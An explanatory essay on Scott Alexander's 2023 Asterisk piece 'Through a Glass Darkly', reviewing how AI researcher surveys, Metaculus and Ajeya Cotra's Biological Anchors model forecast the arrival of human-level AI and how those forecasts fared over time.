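# Scott Alexander's "Through a Glass Darkly" and the track record of AI timeline forecasts

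## What the essay asks and how it grades forecasts

*Through a Glass Darkly* is a 2023 essay by the American blogger Scott Alexander about forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human beings, and how much to trust them. The title is a phrase from the King James Bible for seeing dimly. Alexander examines three sources of forecasts: surveys of AI researchers, the website Metaculus, where users compete to predict events, and "Biological Anchors" (Bio Anchors), a 2020 model in which Ajeya Cotra worked out a date from the falling cost of computation. He finds serious faults in all three but still thinks they are better than no forecast, and he ends with a range of 10 to 40 years.

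### The author and the magazine

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He has written about science, medicine and the future since 2013, first on the blog Slate Star Codex and since 2021 on its successor, Astral Codex Ten. In 2023 he reviewed other people's AI timeline forecasts in "Through a Glass Darkly". He later did some forecasting himself as a co-author of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. He and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo went through the scenario month by month on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*.

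The essay ran in Asterisk, a quarterly based in Berkeley, California. Alexander announced it on Astral Codex Ten in *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*, where he calls Asterisk "a rationalist / effective altruist magazine". Rationalists, in this sense, are a loose community who want to reason better under uncertainty, and effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Both groups worried about advanced AI and argued about when it would arrive well before the general public did.

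Asterisk devoted its whole third issue to AI. The editors write in Asterisk's *03* that they began commissioning in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and expected to put most of their effort into persuading outsiders that AI deserved attention. By the time they went to press, prominent AI scientists and a British prime minister had done much of that persuading. Some of the issue's artwork dates from as late as 4 June 2023, and the entry *Asterisk* in an online index of the blog's archive dates Alexander's announcement to 26 June. So the essay came out roughly seven months after ChatGPT, when many readers were asking for the first time whether anyone had predicted it.

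Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, carried only an announcement of the essay, though people sometimes cite the essay as a blog post. The announcement linked to the essay and listed the issue's other articles. In the comments, readers argued about AI and jobs and about whether Alexander's closing range is informative at all.

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, recommended a $730,000 grant to launch the magazine Asterisk, which discloses the funding on its masthead. The same foundation employed Cotra and commissioned the model that Alexander reviews. Alexander also writes that he personally knows some of the surveyed researchers and some of the Metaculus users. These connections do not seem to have made him lenient, since he is hard on all three methods. However, he openly sympathizes with Cotra's central assumption that computing power determines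 the date.

### Why nobody could mark the forecasts

The usual way to check a forecast is to wait for the outcome. In the same issue of Asterisk, the historian Michael Gordin describes how American officials and scientists tried, from 1945 on, to guess when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Anyone could check their guesses once the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. Their problem was easier than forecasting AI, because they were watching one rival build one device and already knew how it worked. The test still surprised them, including those who had got the timing about right.

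In 2023 human-level AI had not arrived, so there was no arrival date to compare forecasts with. A forecast of 2060 might have been right, thirty years too late or forty years too early, and no one could yet tell which. Only forecasts for years already past could be shown wrong. Alexander concedes this before he grades anyone, then looks for indirect evidence about whether the forecasters know what they are doing.

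Alexander grades Cotra's model, the users of Metaculus, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and again in 2022 by Katja Grace, the head of a small forecasting project. He does not grade individual futurists. The essay never mentions Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil or Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose names come up in most arguments about AI dates. They belong to the dispute over Bio Anchors, which Alexander had covered in February 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Treating them separately is also practical, because an outsider can look for patterns in the errors of Grace's researchers, who predicted dozens of events in each survey, and of Metaculus users, who have predicted thousands, but not in those of a futurist who has named one year for one event.

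### What the dates mean

Most of the dates in the essay are median forecasts. A single forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Grace's survey combines the two. Each researcher gives a year by which the event has even odds of having happened, and the headline figure is the median of those years.

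Cotra's median of 2052 is the midpoint of a wide range of possible dates, though it is easy to misread as a prediction that human-level AI will arrive that year. The summary of her report on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), an audio edition of the blog, also gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2031 and a chance of almost 80% by 2100. Arrival in 2035 would therefore be early by her model but not extremely unlikely. It would count only somewhat against her, which is one reason a single outcome can't settle how good a forecaster is.

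The methods also forecast different events. Grace asked about *high-level machine intelligence*, which she defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cotra forecast *transformative AI*. The term usually means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, but Alexander uses it for AI that can do anything humans can. Metaculus has no single definition, and its two most popular questions on the subject each list tests that an AI must pass.

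| Method | Where the date comes from | The event |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher surveys | The middle answer among researchers who had published at one of two leading AI conferences | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Metaculus | Users' forecasts, with more weight for users who have been right before | An AI passes a fixed list of tests, including a Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation |
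| Bio Anchors | Cotra's calculation from computing needs, prices and spending | Transformative AI, in Alexander's sense of AI that does everything as well as humans |

Alexander warns in passing that these are "slightly different questions", and the differences can matter. A machine that could do every job but cost ten times as much as the people it replaced would meet Alexander's definition of transformative AI but not Grace's definition of high-level machine intelligence. AI that remade the economy as thoroughly as steam did but couldn't do a plumber's job would be transformative in the usual sense but would meet neither Alexander's definition nor Grace's.

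The Metaculus tests are easier to meet than either. Metaculus users expected a gap of one to five years between an AI that meets the tests and one that beats humans at everything. That gap is small compared with the decades separating some of the forecasts, so differences in definition explain part of the disagreement between the methods, but probably not most of it.

### Three substitute tests

Alexander tests forecasts for accuracy on nearer events, consistency between answers, and stability over time. He lists these tests in a single sentence near the end of the essay, after he has used them.

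**Accuracy on nearer events.** If a forecaster said in 2016 that a robot would be able to make a bed by 2020, and a robot managed it in 2020, her date for human-level AI deserves a little more attention. Grace's survey suits this test because she also asked about 32 milestones, specific achievements such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. A good set of medians should turn out too early about as often as too late. That alone is a weak standard, because someone could be wildly early half the time and wildly late the other half, so Alexander also checks how far off the misses were. Grace had asked for the years by which each milestone had a 10% and a 90% chance of having happened, and he counts the events that fell outside that span. (He calls it a 90% confidence interval. Strictly it is an 80% interval, since the forecaster leaves a tenth of the probability on each side.)

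Alexander acknowledges that grading the forecasts takes judgment, because people disagree about when an AI first did something "as well as a human". The larger worry is that skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term forecasting, since someone might know the field well enough to see two years ahead but have no idea what will happen in thirty.

**Consistency between wordings.** A builder who names 2030 as the year by which a bridge has a 50% chance of being finished, but then puts the chance of finishing it by 2030 at 20%, has given conflicting forecasts of the same event. When answers differ only because the question was worded differently, psychologists call it a framing effect. A large framing effect suggests that the respondents had no settled view and made up a number on the spot.

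This test is the cleanest of Alexander's three because it requires no knowledge of the future. However, it can only reveal bad forecasts, since a person who answers "the year 2300" to every version of the question is consistent even if that date is wrong.

A forecaster's predicted date should stay stable over time unless there is major news. If she says 2050 one year, 2035 the next and 2048 the year after without such news, she is probably reacting to the mood around her. A forecaster who says "thirty years away" every January sounds consistent but is pushing the date back a year each time.

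Stability is the hardest of the tests to interpret, because good forecasters change their minds when they learn something, and a stubborn one can hold the same wrong date for decades. Alexander approves of Cotra for revising her estimate in light of new information, but he also regrets that a detailed model did not protect her from changes in the news. Stability is also harder to judge when definitions change. Cotra brought her date forward in 2022 partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative AI, and that part of the shift is not evidence of whether her view of AI progress was stable.

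Alexander applies all three tests to the surveys, but not to every method. For Metaculus, he cites a good record of accuracy on other questions and describes how the headline date moved, but says little about consistency except that the site's two main AI questions rise and fall together. He does not test the accuracy of Bio Anchors in the essay, although this was possible in principle, because the model contains yearly assumptions about prices, spending and technical progress that can be compared with what happened. He made that comparison three years later in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and learned more about the model from it than from the movement of the headline date.

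### The marks and the range

Alexander notes that the surveys' headline date barely moved in six years, but the answers changed enormously with the wording of the question, and the 2022 respondents predicted that some things AI had already done were still in the future. He thinks Metaculus forecasters clearly know something about AI, yet their headline date moved by 15 years in three years, and they could not agree on why. He says Bio Anchors did best "in some sense", because Cotra stayed consistent with herself and moved her date by only 12 years, from 2052 to 2040.

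Alexander immediately takes back most of that last compliment because it measures only how one person chose to revise her own estimate. He could also have pointed out that Cotra's estimate moved 12 years in two years, a rate of six years per year, compared with five for Metaculus. The surveys were by far the most stable, and Bio Anchors was the least.

He concludes from these three flawed sources that people should plan on transformative AI arriving 10 to 40 years from the time of writing, or 2033 to 2063 counting from 2023, with a wide margin for error on both sides. The range roughly covers the medians he had. In 2022 these were the late 2020s or early 2030s for the Metaculus questions, 2040 for Cotra and the 2050s for the researchers. The Metaculus dates fit the range once one adds the one to five years that its users expected between AI passing the tests and beating humans at everything.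 Alexander notes that the range does not cover the researchers' answer to a differently worded question, which was more than a century away in the 2016 survey.

Alexander attaches no probability to the range, which makes it hard to grade. A reader cannot tell from the essay whether he thought the chance of an arrival before 2033 was 5% or 25%. He presents the range as the best guess that current forecasting methods support, not as his personal estimate, and argues that an individual who adjusts it by instinct will probably do worse. He published his own estimates in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. There he used yet another definition of the event, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

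## The surveys of AI researchers

Grace ran her surveys through AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop. In May and June 2016, she and four co-authors emailed 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses, a rate of 21%.

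Each researcher got four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random. Half gave the years by which each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that each would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, whether or not anyone has done it.

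Grace repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions. She and her colleagues contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) responded, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

To get the headline dates for high-level machine intelligence, Grace's team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2061 in the first survey and 2059 in the second, though the team later corrected the second date to 2060. The milestone dates in Alexander's essay are just the median answers from the half of the researchers who were asked to name years.

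### Marking the 2016 dates

In 2023, Alexander judged when AI had first reached each of the 32 milestones, and he called the researchers' accuracy "mind-boggling". He counted six milestones that came earlier than the researchers' median and six that came later. Two came in exactly the predicted year, 2019 for playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker and 2023 for writing a good high school history essay. Only one fell outside the researchers' 10% to 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it hadn't.

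His table doesn't quite support the count. Six milestones did come early, but at least eight were late. Three of those (grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists and answering simple factual questions) arrived within a year after their predicted dates. Another five still hadn't happened by the time their dates passed: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, quick learning of Atari games, and folding laundry. Translation, due in 2023, would make a ninth. The only obvious way to get six late milestones is to count the first three as on time and translation as late.

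A reader of Alexander's blog pointed out that the timing of his count also biased it. In 2023, a milestone dated 2026 could already count as early but could not yet count as late. This matters a lot here because 15 of the 32 milestones had a median of 2026, and all six early arrivals came from that group. None of the eleven milestones dated 2023 or sooner came early. So the researchers were too optimistic about the milestones they thought were close, which were largely games and robotics, and too pessimistic about several they put ten years off, most of which involved language.

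Alexander's best example, the history essay, is weaker than it looks. The year 2023 comes from researchers who were asked to name years. Those who were asked for probabilities put the chance at 25% by 2026 and 50% only by 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and got 2026, the date in their paper's abstract. Only 42 of the 352 researchers saw the question, and about twenty of them were asked for years, so the 2023 prediction that Alexander credits to a "panel of 352 experts" rests on those twenty or so people.

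A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities had marked the same milestones in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He found ten reached, where he estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. His ten are the same as Alexander's, except that he left out the history essay, because a teacher had given two essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or less. (He later said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, probably did meet the standard.)

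He also gave the researchers a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have given 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29. Shuffling their dates at random among the milestones gave 0.31, though he shuffled only once. These comparisons are evidence that the 2016 group knew something, but 0.21 is not much better than 0.25. His method probably understates their skill a little, since he rounded most of their probabilities down.

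### The 2022 dates

By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by mid-2023, all earlier than the researchers surveyed in 2022 had predicted. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

Three of the milestones had been met before the survey started. Pluribus, a poker program, beat top professionals in 2019, and all three judges Alexander consulted agreed that it met the poker milestone. The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. Grace had kept such items so that the two surveys would match. Alexander considers whether they worked as trick questions, with respondents assuming they must have misunderstood. To check, he looks at five milestones that ChatGPT met within four months of the survey's close. The researchers had put these between four and ten years away, so trick questions explain little of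 their error. The error is larger under the survey's definition of "feasible", which covered anything a leading lab could build within a year. A leading lab released a system with these abilities in November 2022, so the right answer was "already".

Alexander's first table marks two milestones as reached, building a 3D model of a scene from a video (2021) and transcribing accented speech in noise (2022), but his second and third tables mark both as not reached. This matters little for the 2022 survey. The researchers had dated both milestones to 2027, so including them would make the record eleven early out of eleven. It matters more for the 2016 survey, because if the later tables are right, the count drops to four early and eight or nine late, and "no consistent bias" is no longer a fair description. The Rethink Priorities researcher counted both as reached, which favors the first table.

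Alexander also reports a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected the milestones to be reached and what happened. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.) Comparing their predicted dates with whether each milestone had been reached by mid-2023 gives a correlation of 0.18. With 32 milestones, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about three times in ten, so it is weak support for his later argument that the forecasts contain some information.

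Part of the reason is that the answers were coarse. Sixteen of the 32 median forecasts in 2022 were exactly five years away, and another six were exactly ten. When researchers give the same round number for Lego, poker and the Putnam mathematics competition, their answers don't put the three in any order.

### The gap between tasks and jobs

The first warning sign Alexander identifies in the 2016 survey is a framing effect. Grace asked some researchers when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The first group predicted 2061 and the second predicted 2138.

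An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. In another odd result, AI Impacts reports a median of 40 years for machines to master all tasks but 50 years for them to take over the single job of AI researcher.

The two groups were different people, and only 97 answered the question about occupations, so one might suspect a fluke. The third survey, which Grace ran in October 2023, makes that unlikely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give both dates for all three surveys:

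| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differ in more than whether they ask about tasks or occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The one about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through specific jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have estimated when employers *would* replace workers, though they were told to ignore that.

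These explanations are reasonable, but the headline date is still unreliable, because a reminder about surgeons might move it by seventy years or more. Alexander compares the gap to one in a 2010 poll, in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2016, the median researcher asked for a year gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 40 years, while the median researcher asked for a probability gave 30%. Grace (2017) found that the median researcher thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 milestones were more likely than not within ten years, depending on the wording. Alexander used the wording that produces earlier dates. With the other wording, the 2016 researchers would have looked too pessimistic about language, and the 2022 researchers would probably have looked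 even worse than they did.

### Platt's Law and the moving dates

The second warning sign is what Alexander calls Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts put human-level AI about 30 years after the date of the forecast. Thirty years is near enough to interest the audience but far enough away that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check the prediction. People have also cited the law to criticize Cotra's model, whose median was 32 years away.

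Grace's respondents didn't follow the law literally, since they answered 45 years to one question and 122 to the other. But Alexander thinks they may have reasoned similarly, by picking a number of years that sounded right. If "hard, but people are making progress" always translates into six years, someone asked in 2016 will say 2022, and someone asked in 2022 will say 2028. If the thing happens in 2023, the first person will look much better at forecasting than the second, although neither knew when it would happen.

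To test this, he measured how many years later each milestone's predicted date was in the second survey than in the first. A shift of zero means the researchers named the same year both times, while a shift of six means they put the milestone as far away as before, since six years had passed. Laundry moved from the middle of 2021 to 2027, a shift of 5.5 years, so it stayed almost as far away. The mean shift was about one year, but three milestones whose dates moved much earlier lower it: theorems (29 years), the Putnam competition (24) and a bestselling novel (14). The median was three years. Alexander concludes that the researchers were about halfway between keeping the same dates and keeping the milestones the same distance away.

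However, that median of three years combines two quite different groups. Nine milestones had 2016 forecast dates that had arrived by 2022, and all nine dates moved four to eight years later. A researcher who believed in 2022 that AI still couldn't fold laundry could no longer forecast 2021, and was right to move the date. Poker and image grouping are exceptions, since AI had already done both. For the other 23 milestones, whose dates were still ahead, the median shift was just one year later. Eight of them went from exactly ten years away in 2016 to exactly five years away in 2022, which moved their dates from 2026 to 2027.

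The headline date also barely moved. It went from 2061 to 2060, when it would have gone to 2067 if the forecast had stayed the same number of years away. Platt's Law therefore probably explains less of the 2022 failure than Alexander suggests, because many of the researchers' dates were fairly stable and language models could do the tasks before those dates.

### Did the experts change?

Another of Alexander's readers attributed the contrast between the surveys to a change in who counted as an expert. By his figures, NeurIPS published about 400 papers in 2015 and 2,400 in 2021. He argued that a researcher in 2016 could still follow most of the important work at the conference, while the typical author in 2022 had two or three years of experience and knew only a specialty. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered the 2016 survey.

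The claim about experience is poorly supported. The median respondent in 2016 had a six-year career, and the median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI. Grace and colleagues also found in 2016 that neither seniority nor citations predicted when a researcher expected high-level machine intelligence. Specialization is a more plausible explanation, since a computer vision researcher has no particular reason to follow poker and could miss a famous result from three years earlier.

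The direct way to separate the two explanations is to ask the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that matched 49 people with their answers from 2016. AI Impacts also gave returning participants their old questions in 2022. But the 2019 survey was too early to test a failure involving ChatGPT, and its 49 matched participants were spread over 32 milestones, leaving very few answers to compare for each.

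### The 2023 survey

Grace's third survey went to authors from six leading AI conferences and journals instead of two, and drew 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. By then ChatGPT had been out for almost a year. The forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by one year in the previous six years. The wider pool doesn't seem to be the reason, because respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

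This removes the only reason Alexander had given for praising the surveys in June 2023, which was their stable headline date. It was sensible for researchers to revise their forecasts a lot after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the revision also means that the earlier stability did not show they had foreseen those advances.

The milestone dates moved much less. Grace and colleagues report that they came forward by one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. If researchers built up their date for human-level AI from the steps along the way, one would expect it to move together with the milestone dates. The wording of the question also still mattered a great deal. Respondents asked for probabilities put machines doing every task 34 years away, while those asked to name years put it 17 years away.

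### Seven milestones

Alexander marked all seven milestones as not reached in 2023. The descriptions follow the survey's full wording, which sometimes describes an easier or harder task than the short version in his tables.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 2020 | 2024 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2021 | 2027 |
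| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2046 | 2032 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 |
| Routinely and autonomously find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 |

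Both groups of researchers expected Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI reached, but it is the one result Alexander places outside their 2016 range. He jokes that godlike future machines will still be losing at it. His readers suggested that the labs that had beaten humans at Go were working on proteins and had no interest in a phone game. If they are right, the milestone may have been feasible in the survey's sense for years, and the forecast may not be a miss. The researchers had predicted what a top lab could do if it tried, while Alexander judged the forecasts by what AI had done.

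The missed forecast for laundry is harder to excuse, since a robot that folds clothes as fast as a shop worker would be worth a lot of money. No robot had done this by 2023, so the date from the 2016 survey was at least a year or two too early. Alexander's table lists the task as folding "as well as the best humans", which is a higher bar than the survey's. The race and the hit song were both forecast for 2026 and can't have happened more than three years early.

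The song and novel milestones are also hard to judge, because the survey required work *good enough* for the charts, while Alexander's version of the novel milestone requires an actual bestseller. A dull book could sell because an AI wrote it, and an excellent one could sell nothing for lack of a publisher. Researchers moved their forecast for the novel fourteen years earlier between 2016 and 2022, and roughly another six years earlier in 2023.

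The outcome is much clearer in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

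So AI could prove theorems of the standard of top journals by 2026, forty years before the 2016 survey's median and eleven before the 2022 survey's. The survey's full wording also requires the machine to work on its own and choose its own theorems. A human had chosen the Riemann Hypothesis long ago, and Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). But few theorems in top journals are nearly as hard. The Putnam competition, whose problems already have known solutions, should be well within reach of the same systems.

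The researchers surveyed in 2023 also estimated when AI would solve a long-standing math problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem, without human help. They put this new milestone 27 years away, in 2050, and proving publishable theorems 22 years away, in 2045.

In the 2016 survey, researchers asked to name years gave publishable theorems a 10% chance by 2026, and those asked for probabilities gave 5%. But the 2022 researchers moved their dates for both theorems and the Putnam a long way in the right direction. On mathematics, at least, the 2022 group did better than the 2016 group, although Alexander had found it much worse.

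## The compute model and the dispute over trusting it

Ajeya Cotra's model avoids the surveys' problem with wording because she calculated a date instead of asking people for one. She based it on how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford that much. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the September 2020 post releasing the model, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

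### From brains to dates

Researchers count training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23. Nobody knew how many FLOP a human-level system would take, so Cotra used the one example of general intelligence available, the human brain, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has several possible answers, which she called anchors. Alexander's 2026 review mentions five, but the research institute Epoch AI lists six in its guide to the report:

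| Anchor | What Cotra estimated | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As above for brain-sized networks, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
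| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

The "horizon" is how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A change to a program that predicts the next word can be judged at once, while a change to one that plans research projects might take months to judge. Cotra multiplied the computation per second of experience by the number of seconds required, so a horizon a thousand times longer makes training take roughly a thousand times more computation. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

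For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

When the required computation becomes affordable depends on three trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Each trend eventually levels off, with spending, for example, capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP.

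The three trends determine the growth of *effective compute*, the computation available for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 12/log10(*g*) years. Cotra's long-run rates are about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.3, which multiply to roughly 2.5 a year. At that rate, getting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, slightly above the medium-horizon anchor, takes 30 years, until 2050.

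The full model repeats this for every anchor, with a range of possible values around each, which produces the 10% chance by 2031 and the 2052 median. Strictly, both dates are for when someone can afford the training. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI, given more weight to short horizons, and found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. In the simplified example, that last correction alone moves the date two and a half years earlier.

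### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded an early research institute on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the approach was hopeless. He argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that there is no reason to expect brains and computers to use computation equally efficiently. In his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared this to how cars don't move by contracting leg muscles and planes don't fly by flapping their wings. On this view, the number of operations in a brain reveals little about how many a machine needs, and the number performed by nematodes over a billion years reveals even less.

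Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would use computing power in ways Cotra's model didn't account for. Cotra did allow for existing methods becoming steadily more efficient. His prediction also gave him a reason to expect AI before the 2050s, because either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find better ones in the intervening decades.

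In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended the focus on computation. He thought it explained more of the progress in AI because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that a steady supply of researchers can still keep producing new algorithms. She doubted that any reasonable amount of computation would let an old search method match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players.

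Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had chess data that partly supported both of them. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than a thousand. But software looked much more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs hardly improved on faster machines. So the share of progress that comes from computation depends on the level of performance being explained.

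Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's model in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He treated the model as a tool for informing a forecast and pointed out that Cotra had presented it that way. Her defenders also saw the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound. Even on that anchor, the model gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. The upper-bound argument is a good answer to the complaint about nematodes, but it gives less support to the model's median, which depends mostly on the three neural network anchors.

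### The earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky's main historical example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had also compared computers with brains. Yudkowsky said Moravec had predicted human-level AI for 2010, but several commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread him. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that if hardware kept improving, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years. Ten years after the book, he predicted brain-equivalent personal computers in the 2020s.

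Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, also extrapolated from the falling price of computation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected human-level AI by 2029 and the "Singularity", a far larger transformation, in 2045, which is why writers give different dates for his forecast. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

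| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Supercomputer with a brain's computing power | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec | 1988 | Machines surpass people in every important way | 2038 | 50 |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | AI surpasses humans | About 2010 | 9 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | 24 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | 40 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Training a transformative AI is affordable | 2052 | 32 |
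| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 18 |

Moravec's forecast is a weaker precedent than Yudkowsky suggested. Alexander thinks Moravec's approach failed because he estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like system and overlooked the much greater amount needed to train one. Cotra's model estimates the computation needed for training, so it at least corrects that error.

Yudkowsky also objected that 2052 fits Platt's Law, the tendency to put human-level AI about 30 years away. That is a reason to check the calculation, but it doesn't identify a wrong step. The dates in the table range from 9 to 50 years ahead, and Cotra's own forecast went from 32 years away to 18 in two years, rather than staying near 30 as the law would suggest.

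Alexander left the dispute open in his 2022 review, calling the method "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". He did make Cotra look better at the time by contrasting her 169 pages of equations and graphs with Yudkowsky's essay, a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky defeats opponents he has made up.

### What went wrong with 2052

Alexander returned to the model on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, when 2052 no longer looked plausible, and compared Cotra's assumptions with what had actually happened. He relied on John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to grade Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

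Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, even though few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much on data centers. She missed that companies would also run each training job for longer. Her big error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. It was actually about 200%, so the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds every year.

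She had taken her estimate mainly from a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, which is progress of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet do that for transformative AI. The study's rate was about a third of the real one, and her adjustment more than halved it.

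Alexander's explanation is that matching an old result is an easy task on which most of the gains have already come, while progress at the frontier is faster. He also credits Cotra with candor for writing that, of the model's four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

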